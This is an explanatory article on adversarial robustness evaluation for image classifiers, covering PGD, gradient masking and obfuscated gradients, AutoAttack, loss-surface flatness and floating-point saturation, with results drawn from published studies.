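# Gradient masking and flattened loss surfaces: why PGD can overstate robustness and what AutoAttack's black-box attack can and cannot reveal

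## Adversarial attacks and what robust accuracy measures

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to cause errors. Most work concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes such as "cat" or "truck". A change too small for a person to notice can make an ordinary classifier label a cat as a truck. Researchers have proposed many defences against this, and they usually test a defence by attacking it. The most common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses the model's own gradients, which describe how a small change in each pixel would affect its error. Some defences make those gradients unreliable without removing the errors. PGD then fails to find the errors, and the model looks more robust than it is. To catch such cases, many researchers also run AutoAttack,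 a fixed set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients.

### Which changes count

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a permitted limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. The taxonomy of attacks from NIST, the US standards institute, similarly defines it as a modified sample that resembles the original, for instance by some measure of distance, but alters the model's prediction (NIST, 2025).

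Without a limit on how much an image can change, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a truck, and a different label would be correct. A threat model sets this limit. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, use the term broadly to cover the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, but benchmarks for image classifiers usually reduce it to a limit on distance. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it as the set of all valid images z with d(x, z) ≤ ε, where x is the original image, d is a measure of distance and ε (epsilon) is the attacker's budget.

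Under the l-infinity norm, the distance between two images is the largest difference in any single value. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale these numbers to lie between 0 and 1, which is why the budget is written as a fraction. The attacker may change all 3,072 numbers, but each by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. The permitted images form a cube around the original, usually called a ball.

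The l-2 norm measures the straight-line length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. The usual CIFAR-10 budget under this norm is 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale. An attacker could use all of it on one number, moving it by half its range, or spread it evenly, moving each number by only about 2.3 levels. Changing every number by the full 8 levels gives an l-2 length of about 1.74, well over that budget. A robustness figure therefore means little unless its norm and epsilon are reported with it.

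Real attackers need not respect such limits, and Carlini and colleagues call the setting highly limited. They still defend it, because a model that fails against these tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones, and because an experiment can refute a claim of robustness that specifies a precise limit.

### From class scores to a loss

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, and the class with the largest logit is the model's answer. Softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

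pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. It is close to 0 when that probability is close to 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The margin is computed directly from the logits. It is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit, so it is negative when the model misclassifies the input.

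Suppose a three-class classifier assigns a picture of a cat logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for truck. The probability of "cat" is about 0.87, the loss is 0.14 and the margin is 2. An attacker then alters the picture, and the logits become 3.5, 4 and 1. The probability of "cat" falls to 0.37, the loss rises to 1.00, the margin drops to −0.5, and the picture is misclassified as a dog.

Loss and margin usually move together, but only the sign of the margin determines whether the attack has worked. With ten classes, a loss above ln 10 (about 2.30) guarantees an error, because the correct class then has less than a tenth of the probability and some other class must have more. A loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) guarantees a correct answer. Between these values, the answer can be right or wrong.

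### How PGD searches

With the model's weights held fixed, the loss is a function of the input image alone. Researchers call this function the loss surface, and PGD tries to climb it without leaving the permitted region. ("Descent" is a leftover from training, where the aim is to bring the loss down.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the method at the centre of both attack and defence. For the l-infinity ball its update is:

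xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) ]

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y the correct class, L the loss, α the step size and Π the projection back into the permitted region.

The gradient ∇ₓ L is a list of 3,072 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image, one for each colour value. Each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly with the others fixed. One forward and one backward pass through the network compute the whole list. The sign function keeps only the direction of each number, so each value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by exactly α. This suits the l-infinity budget, which limits each value separately and so allows all of them to move by the full amount at once. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, the best attack would move every value by its full allowance in the direction of the sign. For an l-2 ball, the attacker instead divides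 the gradient by its length and takes a step of length α along it, so the values that most affect the loss move furthest.

Projection keeps the change to the input within the budget. For example, with a budget of 8, a colour value that starts at 100 may range from 92 to 108. If a random start puts it at 103, the step size is 2 and the gradient stays positive, the value moves to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. The value must also stay between 0 and 255. For an l-2 ball, the projection shrinks the whole change to length ε if it is longer than that.

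The attack starts from a random point because the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide. An attacker can also restart the search from many random points and count the image as fooled if any run succeeds. Mądry and colleagues used restarts against a robust network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network classified 93.2% of the images correctly after 40 steps from a single start. Its accuracy fell to 90.4% with 40 steps from each of 20 starts, and to 89.3% with 100 steps from each of 20 starts.

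The PGD setup has changed little since. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a framework for automated robustness testing, runs PGD by default for 100 steps of size 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which proposes a new defence, reports results for 20-step PGD, 100-step PGD and AutoAttack.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the highest loss in the ball, because it uses only the local slope at the points it visits and the surface can have many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based method would find much higher peaks, though they allowed that isolated ones might exist. They tested ordinary networks and networks they had trained against PGD,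 so their findings may not hold for defences that work differently.

Training against PGD is itself the best-known defence. In adversarial training, the developer attacks each training image using the model's current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over permitted x′ of L(θ, x′, y) ]

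The inner maximum is the attack, which PGD approximates, and the outer minimum over the weights θ is ordinary training. For CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of 2 levels each within a budget of 8. The resulting network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Later robust models also lose accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found that robust CIFAR-10 models trail ordinary models of the same or a similar design by 7.6 percentage points on average.

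### Why the measured figure is a ceiling

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Images it gets wrong without any attack also count as errors. For a given model, a lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack.

A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust at that image, because anyone can run the classifier on the altered image, see the wrong answer and check that the change stays within the budget. How the attacker found the altered image doesn't matter. A failed attack doesn't prove robustness, because the ball around the original image may still contain many adversarial examples that the search missed.

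If PGD fools a model on 40 of 100 test images, the model's robust accuracy under PGD is 60%. If a better attack fools it on 75, the measured robust accuracy drops to 25%. The true robust accuracy, which a perfect attack would give, is then at most 25%, and it could be lower because another attack might fool the model on more images. Results from different attacks can also be combined image by image. If five of the 40 images from the PGD attack are not among the 75, then 80 images have known adversarial examples and the true robust accuracy is at most 20%. Carlini and colleagues recommend this method, which takes the worst result for each image over all the attacks.

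When PGD fails on an image that does have an adversarial example, the evaluation overestimates robustness. It cannot underestimate robustness on the images tested, barring a bug such as an attack that exceeds its budget. A larger test set does not remove this bias. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, point out that an ordinary test loss is an unbiased estimate, whereas the loss under any particular attack is biased below the worst-case loss. They call the gap the model's "obscurity" to that attack, and it can be large. PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up images before classifying them, had a robust accuracy of 75% under the original style of evaluation and below 10% under their stronger attack.

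How loose the ceiling is depends on the model as well as the attack. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested several MNIST models on 1,000 images with an l-infinity budget of 76.5 levels. One came from logit squeezing, a training method that penalises large logits, and another from adversarial training. Only the settings of PGD changed from row to row:

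| PGD settings | Robust accuracy, logit squeezing | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps of 2.55 levels, 1 start | 70.6% | 95.2% |
| 200 steps of 50 levels, 1 start | 39.0% | 92.7% |
| 200 steps of 50 levels, 10,000 starts | 5.0% | 88.0% |

Someone who had run only the first test would have concluded that the squeezed model withstood attack on about seven images in ten. The adversarially trained model's accuracy also fell, but by much less. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was similarly steady, at 56.1% under a single large gradient step, 50.0% under seven smaller ones and 45.8% under twenty. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 model from the same work and measured 44.04%, compared with a previously reported 47.04%.

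A lower bound requires a certified method, which proves that no adversarial example exists within the budget around a given image. Without that proof, a high robust accuracy is only as reliable as the attacks used to measure it. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on submitted models and accepts results from other attacks, therefore aims to show the "best known robust accuracy" of each model. In Bunzel's comparison of 98 RobustBench CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, the average robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.44%. The best model reached 75.28%, which means that AutoAttack found no error on that share of the test images, though some of them may still have adversarial examples.

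### What the attacker can use

A white-box attack, such as PGD, uses the model's internals, including its gradients. A black-box attack submits images to the model and uses only its outputs, which, as NIST notes, may be a confidence for each class or just a label.

A score-based attacker sees the class scores, so it can tell that a small change has cut the lead of "cat" over "dog" even though the answer is still "cat". A decision-only (or "hard-label") attacker sees only the answer "cat", so it can't detect small gains. It can instead start from an image that the model already gets wrong and work back towards the original, keeping only the moves that preserve the error. The Boundary Attack, which Carlini and colleagues suggest for such tests, works this way and often rivals the best white-box attacks, but it needs many more queries.

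NIST justifies white-box testing as a way to learn how a system holds up against the worst-case adversary, though it can seem unfair to the defender because few outsiders have a model's weights. A white-box attacker can also ignore the gradients and run any black-box attack unchanged, so the best white-box attack must do at least as well as the best black-box attack given the same time.

In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, seven-step PGD was most effective, as expected, when it used the network's own gradients, leaving 50.0% robust accuracy. They also ran a form of black-box attack, building the adversarial examples on an independently trained copy and testing them on the original network. Accuracy was then 64.2%, or 86.0% if the copy had been trained only in the ordinary way.

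But the guarantee concerns the best attack at each level of access, and PGD is just one white-box attack. It follows the model's gradients even when they don't lead to an adversarial example. If a score-based search fools the model on images where PGD failed, those images had adversarial examples that PGD missed, and the robust accuracy measured with PGD was too high. Carlini and colleagues treat it as strong evidence of gradient masking when white-box attacks do worse than gradient-free ones. Gradient masking means that a model's gradients don't help to find the adversarial examples that exist.

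## Gradient masking and how it differs from robustness

PGD fails on a robust model because the permitted region contains no adversarial examples. It can also fail on a model with masked gradients, even though the region does contain them. In both cases, the attack runs to its last step, the predicted label is still correct, and the image counts towards the model's robust accuracy.

### Where the term comes from

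*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) used "gradient masking" for defences that produce a model without "useful gradients". Its example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new image the label of the most similar training image. As the image changes, its label stays constant until a training image with a different label becomes the closest, and then switches abruptly. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, even close to a switch.

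Papernot and colleagues argued that an attacker can get the missing gradient directions from another model. Their attack sends synthetic images to the target model, trains a substitute network on the labels it returns, and uses the substitute's gradients to build adversarial examples, many of which also fool the target. They tried this on defensive distillation, an early defence that trains a network on softened class probabilities. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single full-sized step along the sign of the gradient, did poorly with the distilled network's own gradients but succeeded at every distillation setting with the substitute's. They suspected that distillation shrinks gradients only in a small neighbourhood of each training point.

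They saw a similar effect in adversarial training on MNIST. One model was trained on FGSM examples of size 0.15 (on the 0-to-1 scale). FGSM attacks of size 0.3 fooled it 10.12% of the time when computed from its own gradients and 38.54% of the time when computed from a substitute model's. For a model trained on examples of size 0.3, the rates were 0.91% and 1.31%. The first model's large gap is good evidence of masking, but the second model's small gap is much weaker evidence of robustness because both attacks took only one step.

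Later definitions of gradient masking are broader. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) includes gradients that are too small, too noisy or wrongly directed, whether or not the defender intended the masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines masking geometrically, as a local gradient that does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples.

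### Obfuscated gradients and how to get round them

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced a separate term, "obfuscated gradients", for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. It described three kinds: shattered gradients, stochastic gradients, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, either because the defence includes an operation with no useful derivative or because of numerical error. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. A tiny change to a value almost never changes the rounded result, so the derivative of the rounding step is zero. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of successive steps, so the attacker gets a gradient of zero even when the classifier's own gradient would have been useful.

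The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass but replaces the step that lacks a useful gradient with a differentiable stand-in on the backward pass. Rounding returns roughly the image it received, so the identity function, whose derivative is 1, can stand in for it. The attacker rounds the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the rounded image, and applies that gradient to the unrounded one. The gradient is approximate, so the attack usually needs more iterations. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in on the forward pass as well made the attack far weaker or useless.

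They used BPDA against thermometer encoding, which replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Each digit is a step function of the colour value, and on the backward pass they replaced each step with a ramp. The designers' own attack had left the model with 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255, and BPDA reduced that to 0%.

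Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices whenever they classify an image. One such defence rescales a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width of up to 330 pixels and then pads it with zeros to 331. The gradient for one random draw may be a poor guide to the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) instead attacks the average over draws. If t is a random transformation and f the classifier's output, then

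∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ₓ f(t(x)) ]

so the attacker can estimate the gradient of the average by averaging gradients over a sample of draws. The designers of the resizing defence had attacked it over a small fixed set of patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and had dismissed a wider attack as computationally impossible. With EOT, Athalye and colleagues brought the figure to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier erred in ten runs out of ten.

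Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long loop before it classifies. Backpropagation through the loop multiplies many factors. A hundred factors of 0.9 give about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 give about 14,000. With reparameterisation, the attacker avoids backpropagating through the loop, g, by finding a differentiable function h whose outputs g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The attacker then searches over z, and the gradient only has to pass through h and the classifier.

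Defense-GAN illustrates both gradient masking and its limits. It uses a generator network G to turn a list of numbers z into a picture of a digit. The defence searches for the z whose picture best matches the input, then classifies that picture. Athalye and colleagues found pictures G(z) that were close to a real image but misclassified. A perfect search would have returned these pictures unchanged, but the actual search was too imprecise to preserve them. They therefore used BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images. They also used BPDA against PixelDefend, which also involves a very deep computation.

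### Nine defences from one conference

To find out how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose the accepted papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially.

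| Defence | Kind of obfuscation | Test | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 0.031 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered, partly stochastic | ImageNet, normalised l-2 0.005 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 0.031 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 0.031 | 0% |
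| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet, l-infinity 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST, normalised l-2 0.005 | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 0.015 | 15% |

Some of these papers proposed combining their method with adversarial training, but the table gives the result for the method alone. The combination could be worse than adversarial training by itself. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, which BPDA cut to 30%. Local intrinsic dimensionality does not quite fit the list because it was proposed as a way to detect adversarial examples, not as a defence.

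A model is masked when a gradient attack overstates its robustness. Cascade adversarial training, in the last row, is weak but not masked. It keeps only 15% accuracy at half the usual budget, and its original evaluation, which also used a strong attack, gave about the same figure.

### Masking that nobody designed

Masking can also appear in models that were not designed to interfere with gradients. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) traces one case to label smoothing, a common technique that trains the model to be slightly less than fully confident, and treats this masking as separate from the three kinds identified in 2018. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that the limits of floating-point arithmetic caused zero gradients in ordinary classifiers of voting ballots.

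Differentially private training is a clearer case because its purpose is to limit how much a model can reveal about any single training example, which has nothing to do with adversarial examples. At each update, the developer caps the length of each example's gradient at a maximum called the clip norm and adds random noise. Earlier work reported that some settings also made models harder to fool with PGD.

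Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, repeated the test on MNIST with two network designs. In one design, models with a high clip norm and a lot of noise seemed to resist PGD, whose success rate stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100%. The researchers then ran the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label. Within an l-2 distance of 1, it fooled the ordinary model on 19.1% of images and the two seemingly resistant models on 98.3% and 93.6%.

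PGD worked under an l-infinity limit here, so its success rates are not directly comparable with those of the Boundary Attack. Boenisch and colleagues avoided this problem with a transfer test. They built PGD examples on other models within the same l-infinity limit of 0.3, and the seemingly resistant models were among the easiest to fool. In three further models, with settings chosen to provoke masking, most gradients were zero and the rest were extremely large. The other network design showed no such plateau under PGD, so the privacy settings alone do not determine whether a plateau appears. All of this evidence comes from MNIST.

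Adversarial training against a weak attack can also produce masking. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, studied models trained on single-step attacks. Such a model can lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by curving its loss surface sharply around each training image, so that the single step doesn't cause an error. An Inception v3 model trained on ImageNet did the latter. It misclassified 26.6% of test images when the attacker used its own gradients, and 36.3% when the attacker used gradients from an undefended network of a different design.

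Its gradients were also larger than those of an ordinary Inception v3, with an average length of 0.17 compared with 0.10. So this model's gradients were masked, but its loss surface was not flat around the images.

### What a flat loss surface can mean

Papernot and colleagues associated gradient masking with a smoother surface and smaller gradients near the training points, whereas *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026), which proposes a new training loss, treats a flatter surface around the input as a sign of greater robustness. Both can be right, because "flat" may describe the whole region of permitted perturbations or only the area close to the input.

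One example is a two-class model for which a loss above ln 2 (about 0.69) means an error. If an attacker can change a single colour value by up to 8 levels in either direction, the loss over that range can be plotted as a curve.

On a robust model, the loss might be 0.10 at the original value and rise gently to 0.30 at both ends of the permitted range. PGD follows the gradient to one end and fails. Its failure correctly indicates robustness, because no permitted change causes an error.

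On a masked model, the loss might be exactly 0.10 from −8 to +5, then jump to 3.00 at +6 and stay there. The slope at the centre is zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow, yet any increase of 6 levels or more fools the model. With one value to change, a few random starts would find the jump, since three-sixteenths of the range lies beyond +5. With thousands of values, they may miss it. If an error required 20 particular values all to be above +5, a random start would satisfy that about three times in a quadrillion.

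A third surface is rugged. Suppose its loss climbs on average by 0.05 per level, from 0.20 at one end, through 0.60 at the centre, to 1.00 at the other end. Ripples one level long raise and lower the loss by up to 0.05 around this trend. Their slopes reach 0.31 per level, six times the trend, so the gradient points away from the errors at about 45% of points. The surface is therefore masked even though it has no long flat stretches.

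Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, found rugged loss surfaces in six published defences, two of which involve no randomness. EOT does not remove this ruggedness, because it averages over a model's random choices at one point, and the averaged surface may still be rugged. Their attack also smooths the surface by averaging the gradient over random nearby points. Against Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds random noise inside the network, PGD left 50.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. EOT alone lowered this to 49.1% and smoothing alone to 48.7%, but the two together lowered it to 34.8%. Similarly, the evaluation of "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" found that switching off that defence's randomness made its "spiky" surface much smoother but left a significant local minimum.

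The robust surface and the one with the cliff are hard to tell apart at the centre, where both are low and nearly level. The difference becomes visible only if flatness is a property of the whole region. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense via Local Flatness Regularization*, define it that way. Their measure γ is the largest gradient anywhere in the region, where the size of a gradient is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. For every permitted image x′ they prove that

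L(x′) ≤ L(x) + ε · γ

The loss can rise between x and x′ only by accumulating slope along the path, and no pixel value changes by more than ε, which is 8 levels here. On the robust surface the steepest slope is 0.025 per level, so the loss cannot exceed 0.10 + 8 × 0.025 = 0.30, which is too low for an error. On the surface with the cliff the steepest slope is 2.9 per level, so the bound is 23.3, which is too high to rule out an error. A defence that penalises the gradient only at the original image would not penalise the cliff at all.

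The theorem requires the true maximum, which means searching the whole region, much as an attacker must. Xu and colleagues approximated it during training with a PGD-like search, which can miss abrupt changes in the loss. Their model kept 96.82% accuracy on MNIST under 40-step PGD, compared with 95.37% for standard adversarial training. But they tested it only with attacks that follow gradients, so the result does not show which kind of flatness they achieved.

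Standard adversarial training also flattens the loss surface, so flatness alone does not prove gradient masking. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) plots the loss around two CIFAR-10 images for a model trained against seven-step PGD and for one trained with the paper's own method, which needs less computation. Both surfaces were smooth, and the loss changed most along the adversarial direction, which suggests that the gradients were still informative. Eustratiadis and colleagues plotted the loss surfaces of the nine CIFAR-10 defences then ranked highest on RobustBench's l-infinity leaderboard and found them smooth too.

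A flat loss-surface plot does not prove that a model is robust. It shows only two directions in a 3,072-dimensional input space, so it would miss a sharp rise in loss outside that plane. One of the two is usually the gradient direction, which gradient masking makes uninformative. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* plots the loss along the gradient direction and a random one, and concludes from the flatter surface that its models are more robust, even to unseen attacks. The plots alone are not enough to support that conclusion.

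A numerical measure of flatness is not necessarily more reliable than a picture. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) examines a flatness measure that other researchers had used to certify robustness. The certificate omits the slope of the loss on the assumption that training has reached a minimum. But the slope can be nonzero for individual examples even when the average loss is at a minimum, and in one case the certificate's formula underestimated the rise in loss by a factor of more than 210. The measure can also grow without limit when the same amount is added to every logit, which does not change the model's predictions.

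Flatness sometimes refers to a different surface, the loss as a function of the weights. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how sharply a network's activation functions bend. Accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when the bend was moderate, which was also when the loss was least curved in the weights. This finding concerns which training outcomes generalise well, and gives little indication of whether PGD can find an adversarial example near a particular image.

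### Masking as a matter of degree

So far a model has been either masked or not. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, argues for a scale instead and tests several ways to measure it on CIFAR-10 models. One is the average length of the gradient. Another is the cosine similarity between the change that FGSM makes and the change that PGD makes, which is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if they are unrelated. Four of the models show why a single label is too crude. All attacks here had a budget of 8/255:

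| Model | Gradient length | FGSM–PGD similarity | Accuracy, FGSM | Accuracy, PGD | Accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step training at 16/255 | 0.742 | 0.07 | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 0.022 | 0.45 | 76.0% | 73.5% | 39.0% |
| PGD training at 8/255 | 0.020 | 0.72 | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 0.009 | 0.72 | 64.0% | 60.5% | 57.0% |

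The accuracies are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a sample of about 200 images, so differences of a few points mean little, but the large differences are informative. Single-step training produced a model that classified 71% of unaltered images correctly and 77% after an FGSM attack, so the attack made the images easier to classify. PGD, however, fooled this model every time. The model's gradients mislead a single-step attack but are still useful enough for a multi-step attack to succeed, so the severity of masking depends on the attack.

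Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence, is the more serious case for anyone who relies on PGD. Its gradients are about as large as those of the PGD-trained model, so gradient size does not reveal the masking. Yet PGD overstates its robust accuracy by at least 34.5 points, compared with at least 2 for the PGD-trained model. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is still 39%. This is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, but it is consistent with the model being robust on some images and masked on others.

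Gomes judges the two best measures to be FGSM–PGD similarity and how little PGD changes direction from one step to the next. Both take much less computation than AutoAttack, but they rely on PGD to find the right direction, which is a drawback when PGD itself is in doubt. The similarity measure makes the single-step model look far worse than Adversarial Interpolation, although PGD measures the single-step model's robustness correctly and Adversarial Interpolation's very badly. Gomes adds that the values vary with network design, so a researcher needs a trusted robust model of the same design for comparison.

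More recent work also uses graded measures. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) measures how much the gradient varies under small random input noise and how its length changes during an attack. Tracking length separately helps distinguish a gradient that keeps changing direction from one that only grows or shrinks.

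## How a loss surface defeats PGD

Under an l-infinity limit, PGD uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so a slope of 10⁻³⁰ moves a colour value by as much as a slope of 1. A small gradient alone should therefore not stop PGD, although researchers list small gradients among the causes of gradient masking.

PGD can fail because computers store numbers with limited precision. If a model is extremely confident, the software may round a tiny slope to exactly zero, which has no sign and so gives PGD no direction. This is known as saturation. PGD can also fail when the signs are correct, because they describe the loss surface only near the current image. On a rugged surface, following them may lead to a nearby peak where the loss is too low to cause an error.

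### How confidence turns a gradient into zero

Croce and Hein trace saturation to the formula for the cross-entropy loss. For an image of class y with logits z, the loss is

L = −z_y + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

and its gradient with respect to the image is

∇L = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ (summing over the wrong classes i)

where the p's are the softmax probabilities. A step along this gradient lowers the logit of the correct class and raises the others, giving most weight to the likeliest wrong answers.

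Suppose there are only two classes, cat and dog, and the image shows a cat. If the margin is m, the probability of "dog" is 1/(1 + eᵐ). The two probabilities add up to 1, so the gradient simplifies to

∇L = p_dog · (∇z_dog − ∇z_cat)

The bracket is the direction in which the margin falls fastest. Greater confidence makes p_dog smaller, but this scales every entry of the bracket by the same positive number, so in exact arithmetic no entry would change sign.

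Software, however, computes the two terms separately. It multiplies ∇z_cat by p_cat − 1, and ∇z_dog by p_dog. Most networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have about seven significant digits. Just below 1, neighbouring numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a probability of 0.999999998 becomes exactly 1. Near zero the numbers are much closer together, and the smallest positive one is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. Three margins show the effect:

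| Margin | True p_dog | Computed 1 − p_cat | Computed p_dog | Computed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 · (∇z_dog − ∇z_cat) |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ · ∇z_dog |
| 120 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵³ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a margin of 5, the gradient is accurate. At 20, the cat term has disappeared, so PGD raises the dog logit and ignores the cat logit. Suppose that brightening a pixel by one level raises the dog logit by 0.1 and the cat logit by 0.3. PGD should darken that pixel, because brightening it widens the margin by 0.2. But only the dog term remains, and it is positive, so PGD brightens the pixel. At 120, both terms are zero, and PGD leaves the image unchanged however many steps it takes.

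By the same arithmetic, the cat term vanishes at margins above about 17. The dog term vanishes above about 104, or above 87 on systems that round the smallest numbers to zero. In 16-bit arithmetic, which some developers use to save time, the limits are about 8 and 17, and in 64-bit arithmetic they are about 37 and 745.

### Rescaling the logits

An image can have a large margin and still be close to an error. If a developer multiplies all of a classifier's logits by 100, the largest logit is still the largest for every image, so the classifier gives the same answers and has the same adversarial examples. But a margin of 1.2 becomes 120, and PGD on the cross-entropy loss then gets a gradient of zero.

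An attacker can undo this by dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss. Dividing a margin of 120 by 10 gives a margin of 12 and a p_dog of 6 × 10⁻⁶, so neither term rounds to zero. With two classes, the recovered gradient has the same direction as the original model's exact gradient. With more classes, the direction can shift because smaller logits spread the weight more evenly over the wrong answers.

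Croce and Hein tested how the scale of the logits affects PGD on a CIFAR-10 model that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. They ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images with a perturbation budget of 0.031, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling the logits alone gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

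Using a different loss also solves the problem. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss is the negative of the margin. In the example, its gradient is ∇z_dog − ∇z_cat, which has no factor that shrinks as confidence grows. Croce and Hein ran six versions of PGD against Atzmon's model on the full CIFAR-10 test set, using three step sizes, each with and without momentum (carrying part of the previous step into the next). The model classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 78.94% under all six versions with cross-entropy, and to between 40.21% and 42.30% with the CW loss.

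Atzmon and colleagues reported 43.17%, so saturation did not inflate their published figure. But anyone who tested the model only with standard PGD would have put its robustness at nearly twice the true level or more.

The CW loss scales with the logits, so Croce and Hein warn that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. To prevent this, their DLR loss divides the margin by another difference between logits. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, 2025) keeps cross-entropy but scales the logits by a factor chosen to minimise floating-point error. In tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this attack was stronger than those using plain cross-entropy, CW or DLR.

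### Confident ballot classifiers

Saturation can occur without a defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* tested ordinary classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. The task is easy, and most of the models were more than 99.9% accurate on clear examples. They were also extremely confident.

The researchers ran 20 steps of PGD on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles and checked whether every entry of the gradient was zero. For a ResNet-20, a common type of image network, the gradient was zero at the first step on all 1,000 images. For a small three-layer network, it was zero on all 500 filled bubbles but on none of the empty ones. A linear classifier had no zero gradients.

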